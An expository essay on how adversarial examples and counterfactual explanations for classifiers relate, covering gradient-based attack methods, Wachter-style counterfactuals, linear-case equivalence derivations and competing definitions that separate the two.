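# Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations for Image Classifiers

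## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their rules by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's labels agree with the ones people gave to a large collection of example pictures. The resulting classifier can work very well even if its engineers cannot say why it gave a particular picture a particular label.

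Researchers often investigate a classifier by changing a picture slightly and checking whether the label changes. An adversarial example is an input close to a real one that the classifier gets wrong, usually because of a change people do not notice. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise, by giving the closest input that gets another prediction. Adversarial examples mostly interest people concerned with security and reliability, while counterfactual explanations come from philosophy and data-protection law.

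Suppose a classifier sorts portraits into "smiling" and "not smiling", and correctly labels a photograph of a woman with a closed, level mouth "not smiling". We then make two altered copies. In the noise copy, every pixel is slightly lighter or darker, but the changes are too small for anyone to see. In the smile copy, the corners of the mouth and the cheeks are raised, and the rest of the picture is unchanged. The classifier labels both copies "smiling". Such a change in the predicted class is called a flip.

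Both copies show something about how the classifier decides. The smile copy picks out the mouth and cheeks, which a person would also have mentioned. The other copy shows that the classifier also changes its label when the face stays exactly as it was, which is arguably more surprising, and nobody would guess it from the smile copy alone.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format these are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each number. Distance and direction in that space follow the same formulas as on a sheet of paper.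 A photograph and a slightly altered copy are two nearby points.

The network turns the vector into one score for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the portrait scores 1.2 for "not smiling" and 0.4 for "smiling", the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and the classifier returns the more probable label, "not smiling". Networks often give a wrong label a probability close to 1, so these values can be poor estimates of how likely a label is to be correct.

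A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points in the space of pictures where its top two classes tie. For the portrait classifier, the boundary consists of every picture that gets exactly 0.5 for each label, and it separates the "smiling" pictures from the "not smiling" ones. Both altered copies have crossed it, but at different places.

Finding a way across requires knowing which changes to the picture affect the network's output, and the input gradient shows this. Training uses a loss, a number that is low when the network gives the right label a high probability. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so the portrait, at 0.69, has a loss of 0.37. During training, the software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. For the input gradient, it holds the weights fixed and does the same calculation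 for each pixel value. The result is 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A large positive number at a spot on the lip means that brightening the spot would quickly make "not smiling" less probable. These rates hold for tiny changes to this picture and may be wrong for larger ones.

### How large a change is

Subtracting the original picture from an altered copy leaves a vector of differences, *r*. A norm is a rule for turning *r* into a single size, and three are in common use:

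- The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences.
- The L2 norm squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root, which gives ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity norm keeps only the largest absolute difference and ignores the rest.

For differences of 0.03, 0 and −0.04 the norms are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04.

The choice of norm greatly affects how the two copies of the portrait compare. If the noise copy changes each of the 150,528 values by one brightness step, 1/255, and the smile copy changes 3,000 values by 0.2 each, the noise copy is about fifty times closer to the original by L-infinity (0.004 against 0.2) and about seven times closer by L2 (1.5 against 11). By L1 the two are almost equally close (590 against 600), and a slightly smaller smile would make the smile copy closer. None of these norms matches human judgement well. Shifting the whole photograph sideways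 by one pixel can produce a large difference under all of them, though no viewer would care.

A perturbation budget, written ε, is the maximum distance allowed between a changed image and the original under a stated norm. With the L-infinity norm and ε = 8/255, all the values in the image can change simultaneously, each by up to eight brightness steps.

### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the smallest change to a picture, measured by L2 distance, that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. They could not compute this change exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. AlexNet, a well-known object-recognition network of the time, labelled every picture in one altered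 set "ostrich", although the pictures looked no different to a person. The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps. Random noise is far less effective than such chosen changes. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right, whereas chosen changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered digits were also misclassified by networks other than the one used to make them, though the second network's error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

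A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))*

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its label, *L* the loss and ∇ₓ*L* the input gradient. Their example, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, is a picture of a panda that the network labels a gibbon after a change about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. For handwritten digits they used a much larger ε of 0.25. People can see this change but can still read the digits easily. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

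A single gradient step is crude because the gradient changes as the image changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for a repeated version, projected gradient descent, as the standard way to search within a budget. With an L-infinity budget, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
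2. Calculate the input gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss for the current label. (To aim for a particular new label, move in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.)
4. Project: pull any value that has gone further than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range back into it. Then return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

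If the gradient keeps the same sign, a pixel value that starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, climbs to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the sign reverses along the way, the value comes back down, which cannot happen in the single-step method. The word "descent" is a little confusing, since the procedure raises the loss by descending on its negative.

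Mądry and his co-authors tested how much the result depends on the starting point by running the procedure from 100,000 random starts around each of a few images of digits and small objects. The end points were far apart, but nearly all had about the same loss. So a noise copy like the one in the portrait example is probably one of many that would work equally well.

The four steps search for a nearby image to which the classifier responds differently, and none of them involves deceit. With small adjustments, the same search can produce a counterfactual image, meaning a changed image that someone offers as a counterfactual explanation.

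### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactuals pose a philosophical problem because we cannot check them by observation. "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" may well be true, but kangaroos have tails. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, the philosopher David Lewis proposed judging such sentences by considering possible worlds, or ways the world might have been. On his account, the sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in all the closest worlds where they have no tails, meaning those that otherwise resemble the actual world as much as possible. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar account at about the same time.

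Lewis explained "close" as "similar", but this leaves open which respects matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Julius Caesar had been in command during the Korean War, whether he would have used the atom bomb or catapults depends on whether the speaker has his brutality or his weapons in mind. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) recounts that Lewis himself admitted similarity remained the weak spot of his theory. The same difficulty arises in choosing a norm for images.

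Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to decisions made by algorithms. Legal scholars were then arguing over whether the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Wachter and her co-authors thought that an explanation could be useful without anyone understanding the inside of the model. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. The general form is that the model gave one result because certain variables had particular values, and would have given another if those values had been different and everything else the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible, which corresponds to Lewis's closest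 world.

A counterfactual explanation describes what the model's output depends on, and need not describe the world. If a woman trusts a man only because he is a Capricorn, then "if he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" is a good explanation of her trust, even though his star sign is a bad reason to trust him. This makes counterfactual explanations useful for studying classifiers, which may also rely on irrelevant features.

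Wachter and colleagues name three uses for a counterfactual explanation. The first is to understand the decision. The applicant learns that her income mattered, and how much more would have been enough, without needing to know how the model works internally.

She can also contest the decision, for instance if the bank has her income wrong. Sometimes the explanation itself provides grounds for a complaint. The three authors trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race, using data known to produce biased models. They calculated what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. For the black students in their examples, who had low predictions, the changes included switching the student's race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged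 doesn't show that the prediction was independent of race, because changing other inputs may be enough to produce the same result.

Finally, she can get a different result next time by earning £45,000 or waiting until she does. This works only if the bank keeps its model and the explanation involves something she can change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals when a single one might be useless to them.

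Loan applications use variables that people already understand, but a model can still respond to them in strange ways. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets on the form than she has. "With two more pets, you would have got the loan" is a true statement about the bank's model. An engineer at the bank can learn something useful from it, but an applicant can also use it to cheat. LMU Munich's lecture slides *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations* use the pets sentence to illustrate both concepts.

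In a photograph, the variables are the brightness values of single pixels. The noise copy of the portrait fits the general form as well as the loan example does: if these 150,528 values had been different in this way, the classifier would have labelled the portrait "smiling". The noise copy is also closer to the original than the smile copy is, by both L2 and L-infinity. But the woman in the photograph could not use it to contest anything or to work out what to do differently. The smile copy is easy to read, but a person or program had to draw the smile, and the drawing may reflect the illustrator's idea of a smile more than the features the classifier uses. Wachter and colleagues thought that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals as explanations for images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, called this puzzle the "explanatory divide":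 the same calculation seems to explain a model in some cases and only to expose a failure in others. When does a change that flips a classifier's label count as an explanation of how the classifier decides?

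## The optimisation problem that both solve

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph and a customer who asks what would have got her the loan can set a computer the same task, which is to find the nearest input that gets the other label. Write *h(x)* for the label that the classifier gives an input *x*, and *d(x, x′)* for the distance between *x* and a changed input *x′*. The task is to

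*minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = y′*

where *y′* is some label other than *h(x)*. For the portrait, *x* is the photograph and *y′* is "smiling". The user chooses the distance, and may also restrict *x′*, for example to pixel values between 0 and 1.

Projected gradient descent fixes the maximum distance in advance, as the budget ε, and searches within it for the input with the highest loss. The other version of the problem searches for the nearest input that changes the predicted class. The two are connected because the smallest budget that contains a class-changing input equals the distance to the nearest one.

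Minimising the distance directly is awkward because a label has no useful gradient. A tiny change to one pixel nearly always leaves the label exactly as it was, so the rate of change is zero until the picture reaches the decision boundary, where the label jumps. Researchers therefore usually replace the condition on the label with a penalty, a number that is large when the classifier's output is far from the wanted one, and minimise a weighted sum:

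*d(x, x′) + λ · penalty(x′)*

The weight λ sets how much the error in the output counts relative to the distance from *x*. If λ is close to 0, moving adds more to the sum than it removes, so *x′* stays near *x*. If λ is large, *x′* moves as far as it must to bring the output close to the target. A user who wants the nearest image with the wanted label tries several weights and keeps the closest result that gets that label. Freiesleben gives this sum as the formula behind both fields, and credits it to Wachter and colleagues for counterfactual explanations and to Szegedy and colleagues for adversarial examples.

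Papers differ over which term they multiply by the weighting constant. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distance, so a large constant kept the picture close to the original, whereas in the sum above a large constant pushes it towards the new label. The two forms are mathematically equivalent but easy to confuse.

### Three methods, term by term

Many classifiers with two classes compute a single score *f(x)*, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs where *f(x) = 0*. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write the method that Wachter and her co-authors proposed as

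*minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)*

Here *s* is a target score, and *s = 0* aims for the boundary. The squared term grows whenever the score misses the target on either side. The weight λ sits on the distance this time, so the user has to lower it step by step until the score gets close to *s*. (Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the user raising it, which fits the version with the weight on the other term.)

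Wachter's team recommended a distance that adds up the absolute changes, as the L1 norm does, after dividing each change by that variable's median absolute deviation. This deviation measures how much the variable usually differs between people, so dividing by it makes a £1,000 change in income and a one-year change in age roughly comparable. The L1 norm also tends to produce answers that alter only a few variables, which are easier to explain to someone.

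The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* puts its weight, a constant *c*, on the penalty:

*minimise d(x, x′) + c · max(0, highest score of any other class − score of the wanted class)*

The scores are the network's outputs before the softmax function. The penalty falls to zero once the wanted class's score matches the highest score among the other classes, and stays at zero if the wanted class's score rises further. Carlini and Wagner also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

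The choice of penalty and solver can matter a great deal in practice. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the smoothed output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built versions of their attack for L2, L-infinity and L0 (which counts the changed pixels), and these found an adversarial example for every image they tried on the defended networks. The older attacks had failed to find adversarial examples that existed close to the original images.

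*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) keeps the condition on the label and simplifies the classifier instead. With two classes, the method works as follows.

1. Calculate the score and its gradient at the current picture.
2. Pretend that the score is linear, meaning that it keeps changing at exactly these rates, and move straight to the nearest point where this pretended score is zero.
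3. If the real label has not changed, go back to step 1.
4. Multiply the total change by 1.02, because the steps tend to end on the boundary and the picture has to land just beyond it.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and moves the image towards the nearest one. Its designers note that this doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, though the changes it finds are very small. On GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network, they averaged 0.19% of the picture's L2 size, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. On one network for the small colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, DeepFool and Szegedy's penalty method found changes of almost the same average size, 2.3% and 2.4% of the picture's, despite working quite differently. DeepFool took about a second per picture and the penalty method over fifty.

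Browne and Swift argued that counterfactual explanations are "formally equivalent to adversarial examples" because researchers define both by the constrained problem at the start of this section. This is hard to dispute as a statement about the problem, since two people who choose the same distance, new label and set of allowed inputs are solving the same problem, whatever their purpose. It is less clear that the methods used in practice return the same *x′*, because they have different penalties and solvers. For a linear classifier we can check this exactly.

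### When the classifier is linear

Let the score be *f(x) = w·x + b*, where *w·x* is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its own weight, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, has this form. A change *δ* to the input alters the score by *w·δ*. Among all changes of a given L2 length, a change along *w* alters the score most, so the shortest path to the boundary runs along *w*. We can therefore write the change as *δ = aw* and look for the number *a*. This change alters the score by *a‖w‖²*, where *‖w‖²* is the sum of the squared weights.

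DeepFool needs the score to become zero, so *f(x) + a‖w‖² = 0*. This gives

*δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²*

The classifier really is linear here, so one step is exact.

For Wachter's method, take the squared L2 norm as the distance, as Pawelczyk and colleagues do, and write *m = s − f(x)* for the target score minus the current one. The quantity to minimise becomes *(a‖w‖² − m)² + λa²‖w‖²*. Setting its derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives *a(λ + ‖w‖²) = m*, so

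*δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)*

With *s = 0*, *m* is −*f(x)*, and the formula differs from DeepFool's only by the λ in the denominator. For any λ above zero, the change covers the fraction *‖w‖² / (λ + ‖w‖²)* of the distance to the boundary, so it reaches the boundary only in the limit as λ goes to 0.

For an input with a positive score and two classes, the penalty in the Carlini-Wagner attack is *max(0, 2f(x′))*. While the score is still positive, the attack minimises *2c(f(x) + a‖w‖²) + a²‖w‖²*, whose derivative with respect to *a* is zero at *a = −c*. The input therefore moves by −*c·w*, which takes it to the boundary when *c = f(x)/‖w‖²*. Raising *c* further does not change the result, because the penalty is already zero at the boundary and moving past it only adds distance. The attack therefore matches the other methods at this value of *c* and at every larger one. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude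 that it matches them at only one value because they use the step −*c·w* for all values of *c*.

Take *w = (3, 4)*, *b = 0* and *x = (1, 0.5)*. Then *f(x) = 3 + 2 = 5* and *‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25*. The table gives the outcome for several settings.

| Method | Setting | Change to *x* | New input | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | before the extra 2% | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 |
| DeepFool | with the extra 2% | (−0.612, −0.816) | (0.388, −0.316) | −0.1 |
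| Wachter | λ = 25 | (−0.3, −0.4) | (0.7, 0.1) | 2.5 |
| Wachter | λ = 0.25 | (−0.594, −0.792) | (0.406, −0.292) | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | *c* = 0.1 | (−0.3, −0.4) | (0.7, 0.1) | 2.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | *c* = 0.2 or more | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 |

With λ = 25, Wachter's method moves the input exactly halfway to the boundary, so the label does not change. With λ = 0.25, it covers 99% of the distance but still stops short. A user can fix this by aiming slightly past the boundary. With *s* = −0.1 and λ = 0.25, the score ends at about −0.05 and the label changes. The example leaves out Carlini and Wagner's limits on pixel values, which would rule out the negative second coordinate.

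There are two versions of this derivation. In the preprint that Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) posted under the same title, the appendix drops a factor of 1/λ while inverting a matrix with the Sherman-Morrison formula. The formula for Wachter's change then comes out as *m·λ·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)*, which must be wrong because it gives no movement when λ is zero and distance is not penalised. The preprint goes on to derive an "optimal" λ of *‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1)* at which the methods supposedly coincide exactly, and notes that this value can be negative, which would reward moving further away. In the example it is 25/24, and putting that into the correct formula leaves a score of 0.2, short of the boundary. The version in the conference proceedings has the correct formula and replaces the optimal value with the limit as λ goes to 0. When both methods aim for the boundary, they therefore agree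 in this limit but not exactly at any positive λ. The distance bounds are the same in both versions, since the dropped factor does not enter them.

### The distance decides which change comes out

The three methods give the same answer in the example because they all measure distance by L2. Other norms give different answers for the same classifier and input.

| Norm to minimise | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | L1 size | L2 size | L-infinity size |
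|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, −1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| L2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| L-infinity | (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.71 |

Minimising the L1 norm puts the whole change into the feature with the larger weight, while minimising L-infinity spreads it evenly. Dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation changes the result again. If the first feature usually varies twice as much as the second, a change in it counts half as much, and the smallest weighted change that reaches the boundary alters the first feature alone, by −1.67. A customer would get a quite different explanation depending on the distance measure, such as "change only this" or "change everything a bit".

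Wachter and colleagues emphasised this point when they defended their method. According to Browne and Swift, they accepted that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought that researchers on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many variables. Browne and Swift agree that changes to a few variables make better explanations, but reply that sparsity can't be the whole difference. Su and colleagues changed only one pixel, and in most cases that was enough to make a network give the picture at least one wrong label. A one-pixel change is as sparse as possible, and people can see it, but it doesn't help them understand why the label changed.

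Wachter's team also argued that adversarial images do not come from the space of real images and so are not the possible worlds that a counterfactual needs. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying, since people make and share artificial images all the time, and some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They instead distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by whether the altered variables mean anything to people.

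### How close the methods come on real data

To see how far the agreement extends beyond the ideal case, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on the distance between Wachter's result and that of each attack, for a score that is linear near *x*. In both bounds, *I* is the identity matrix, *wwᵀ* is the matrix of all products of two weights, and the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

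- Wachter and Carlini-Wagner: distance ≤ *‖(m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖*
- Wachter and DeepFool: distance ≤ *‖(m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) + (f(x)/‖w‖²)I‖ · ‖w‖*

With the other settings fixed, the term in *m* shrinks as the current score gets closer to the target. Pawelczyk and colleagues infer that the different methods should give especially similar results for inputs near the boundary. They saw this on artificial data, 5,000 points drawn from two overlapping clouds in two dimensions, where Wachter's method and DeepFool returned exactly the same points and Carlini-Wagner returned points close by.

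The bounds are weaker evidence of agreement between the two methods than they appear. In the worked example, the DeepFool bound for λ = 25 is 0.5, exactly the distance between the two results. For λ = 0.25, the results are only 0.01 apart, but the bound is 99. The bound is so loose because the matrix stretches vectors at right angles to *w* by roughly *m/λ*, although neither method moves in those directions. This factor grows without limit as λ shrinks, so the bound is useless in the limit where the methods agree. We can instead show that they agree by comparing their formulas for δ directly.

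For the experiments they used three datasets of the kind that people discuss in connection with automated decisions:

- Adult has 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS has 10,000 criminal defendants, and the model predicts whether to release them on bail.
- German Credit has 1,000 loan applications, and the model predicts whether the applicant qualifies.

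On each they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units, with accuracies between 71% and 85%. They then used every method to turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones under the L2 norm, allowing changes to any feature, including ones like age that nobody can change. None of the results violated a bound.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested two methods that search using a generator, a model trained to produce realistic data. C-CHVAE produces counterfactual explanations, and NAE (natural adversarial example) is an attack. An encoder *E* turns the input *x* into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the generator *G* turns codes back into inputs. C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change δ to the code such that *h(G(E(x) + δ))* differs from *h(x)*. NAE looks for the code *z* closest to *E(x)* such that *h(G(z))* differs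 from *h(x)*. Substituting *z = E(x) + δ* shows that the two problems are identical, provided both methods use the same encoder and generator and C-CHVAE has no protected features that it must not change. The original methods used different types of generator. Both search by drawing random codes at a growing distance from *E(x)*, so they can return different inputs even when the problem is the same. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that the distance between the results is at most *L(r₁ + r₂)*, where *r₁* and *r₂* are the distances at which the two searches succeeded and *L* limits how fast the generator's output can change as the code changes.

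To compare the changes on real data, they ranked the features by how much each method had changed them and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They report that each method's highest correlation, between 0.90 and 1.00, was always with a method of the same family, either the three that follow gradients or the two that use a generator. The lowest correlation within a family was 0.88, for Wachter and Carlini-Wagner on the COMPAS data with logistic regression. Correlations between the families ranged from 0.44 to 0.86.

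So whether a method's output was called an explanation or an attack affected the result less than whether the method used a generator. I would give this finding more weight than the high agreement values, because the set-up produces part of the agreement. The two generator-based methods shared one generator. For logistic regression, the formulas above put all three gradient-based changes along *w*, so their rankings should agree perfectly. The measured 0.88 to 0.95 presumably reflects details such as when each optimiser stopped. The small neural networks are a better test, and the gradient-based methods still reached 0.92 to 0.98 on them.

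Pawelczyk and colleagues ended by asking, among other things, whether we want counterfactual explanations to resemble adversarial examples and how a decision maker could tell them apart. Attack methods can also produce ordinary counterfactual explanations. If DeepFool changes a refused applicant's record to show a higher income and a longer credit history, the new record is such an explanation, and nobody has yet shown that the model is wrong about it.

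### A logical relation between explanations and adversarial examples

Another connection does not involve distances. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a relation between the two that generalises a pattern already known from automated fault diagnosis. Unlike a counterfactual, an explanation in this paper is a set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the predicted label whatever values the other features take.

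Suppose a bank's rule approves a loan if the applicant has an income and also has savings or a guarantor, and Anna has all three. There are two smallest sufficient sets:

- income and savings
- income and a guarantor

If either set stays as it is, she gets the loan regardless of the remaining feature. There are also two smallest sets of features whose loss would turn the approval into a refusal:

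- income
- savings and a guarantor

Each set in one list shares at least one feature with each set in the other, because a change that left a sufficient set untouched could not flip the decision. A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The smallest hitting sets of each list are exactly the sets in the other, so either list can be recovered from the other. This relation is called hitting set duality. Ignatiev and colleagues used their generalised version to design algorithms that compute adversarial examples from explanations and vice versa.

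This result holds exactly, without a linear approximation, but it is hard to use for images. Even simple rules can have a huge number of smallest sufficient sets. If a bank approves everyone who ticks at least 11 of 20 boxes, an applicant who ticked all 20 has 167,960 such sets. A photograph has thousands of times as many features, each with 256 levels. Even if someone could compute a list of sufficient pixels, it would not show how far to change any pixel, which a counterfactual explanation must do.

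### From tables to images

The proofs that distance-based methods agree assume a linear score, at least near the input. The problem then has a single best answer, which any competent method will find. Image classifiers are not linear, and even one method can give different answers on different runs, as the scattered end points of projected gradient descent showed. Two attacks, or an attack and a counterfactual method, may well cross an image classifier's boundary at different places.

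This probably helps less than one might hope. The boundaries of plain classifiers (those trained without any defence against adversarial examples) tend to be extremely close to the input image, as DeepFool's 0.19% for GoogLeNet suggests, and a linear approximation may be fairly good over such short distances. Running Wachter's method on the raw pixels of the portrait, with an L2 distance and a plain classifier, will therefore probably produce something like the noise copy, so the equivalence is a real problem for counterfactual images made this way.

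These results don't imply that every counterfactual image is an adversarial example. The smile copy from the first section also satisfies the condition *h(x′) = y′*, but it is much further from the original by L2 than the noise copy, so it is not the solution under L2. It could be the solution under another distance, or if the search were limited to realistic portraits. The only result above that covers either case is the match between C-CHVAE and NAE, two methods that restrict their search in the same way.

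The shared problem also leaves out the true label, the class that competent people would give the image. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong, but the condition *h(x′) = y′* only requires the classifier to give a different answer. If a photograph has been changed so that the person in it is now smiling, the different answer is correct.

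## Definitions that set the two apart

If one search can return both an attack and an explanation, a further condition on the result must separate them. Researchers have proposed conditions on the distance, the realism of the image, the meaning of the change, the true label and the visibility of the change. Under nearly all of these, the noise copy of the portrait is an attack and the smile copy is an explanation, but the conditions give different results for the cases in between.

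### A better distance or a more realistic image

Wachter and colleagues attributed the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals to the distance measures in use and to the altered images being unrealistic. Browne and Swift replied with one-pixel attacks and printed adversarial images, but that reply covers only the distances tried so far, and a better one might exist. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define the ideal in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A distance is aligned with human judgement if every image with the same true label as *x* is closer to *x* than any image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people, because the distance could be used to label any new image correctly by finding the nearest of a few labelled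 examples, one per class.

Even this distance would not exclude adversarial examples. Under it, the portrait of the woman with the level mouth is closer to every other "not smiling" picture than to any picture of a smile. If the classifier wrongly labels even one of those pictures "smiling", the search for the nearest picture with a different label will find a mistake before it reaches a real smile. Freiesleben makes a similar point informally, arguing that a noise-altered image looks almost identical to the original, so any sensible distance must count the two as close. He thinks classifiers are partly at fault because they have not learned the concepts that people use to tell objects apart.

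Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation*, write the demand for realism into the problem itself. Their counterfactual is the solution of

*minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = y′ and P(x′) > η*

where *P(x′)* is the probability of *x′* under the distribution that the data come from, and η is a threshold. Their formula for an adversarial example has no such threshold. They also require that people can see a counterfactual's change, although no term in the formula enforces this.

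Nobody knows *P* for photographs, so in practice a generator has to be used instead. The condition also doesn't exclude attacks, since attackers may prefer realistic images, which arouse less suspicion. For example, NAE, the attack matched with C-CHVAE in the previous section, searches only a generator's outputs.

### Whether the change means anything to people

Browne and Swift concluded that the difference lies in the variables. People reason with income, grades and age, but not with the redness of one pixel, and explaining the label "building" by such a value would be absurd. The features people would mention, such as windows, extend over many pixels in patterns that neither sparse nor diffuse pixel changes capture.

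Browne and Swift's solution is to look for meaningful variables inside the network. In their hypothetical example, one hidden unit (a number that the network computes between the pixels and the scores) reliably responds to hubcaps. An explanation could then be that the network classified the image as a building because this unit had the value 0.32, and would have classified it as a car at 0.87. Researchers have found a unit that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and some that respond to nothing recognisable.

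Freiesleben objects that several teams have made meaningful counterfactual images without any such higher-level variables. One of them used pictures from the other class to find the regions that shift the label. He also points out that if meaningful variables were enough to turn attacks into explanations, nobody would need special attack methods for tabular data. Yet Ballet and colleagues developed one, which mostly changes features that experts say are irrelevant. I think the extra pets on the loan form are a more direct counterexample, because everyone knows what a pet is and the altered form is still a trick.

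These objections count more against requiring meaningful variables than against requiring meaningful changes. A region copied from another photograph consists of pixels, but people recognise what it shows, so a change can be meaningful as a whole even if no single pixel value is. Freiesleben agrees that the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations is "semantic in nature", but he bases it on the true label.

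### Freiesleben's definitions

As before, *h(x)* is the label that the classifier gives *x*, and *d* is a distance that the user chooses.

- An **alternative** to *x* is any input *x′* with *h(x′) ≠ h(x)*.
- An **ε-alternative** is an alternative with *d(x, x′) < ε*.
- A **counterfactual** to *x* is an alternative at the smallest distance from *x*. There may be several.
- An input is **misclassified** if the classifier's label for it differs from its true label.
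- An **adversarial** to *x* is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

A counterfactual explanation is an image as close as possible to the original that the classifier labels differently, whether or not the new label is correct. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but it only has to be close enough to the original.

Freiesleben's main argument for including the true label in the definition of an adversarial example uses an imaginary perfect classifier, which gives the right answer for every input that has one. If we show it a handwritten 3 and search for the nearest input with another label, we may get a 9 that looks much like the 3. This 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because the classifier labels it correctly. Counterfactuals can therefore exist where adversarial examples do not, which answers the claim that the two concepts are identical. The argument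 is compatible with the equivalence theorems, which concern what particular methods return.

The nearest input with another label will probably be a scrawl that people label differently, and Freiesleben allows that such inputs have no true label. The perfect classifier still has to label the scrawl, but no label it gives would be an error. The counterfactual may therefore be less satisfying than the neat 9 in the example.

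He requires maximal closeness of counterfactuals but not of adversarial examples, because people use counterfactuals to infer which features affected a decision. Suppose the closest change that gets a woman her loan is a higher salary, but someone shows her a slightly more distant alternative in which her gender is different as well. She would conclude that her gender had counted against her, although changing it made no difference to the model. An attacker doesn't need the closest change, since an adversarial example further past the decision boundary works just as well and is more likely to fool other models too.

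Choosing the closest alternative protects the loan applicant from the false inference under L1 and L2, but not under L-infinity. Suppose that *x′* is the closest alternative by L1 or L2, and we undo one of its changes. The result is closer to *x*, so it must have the old label, or *x′* would not have been the closest. Every change was therefore needed. The argument fails for L-infinity because undoing one change need not reduce the largest one. If we add a third feature with weight zero to the linear classifier of the previous section, the smallest L-infinity change can alter that feature by up to 0.71, though this has no effect on the label.

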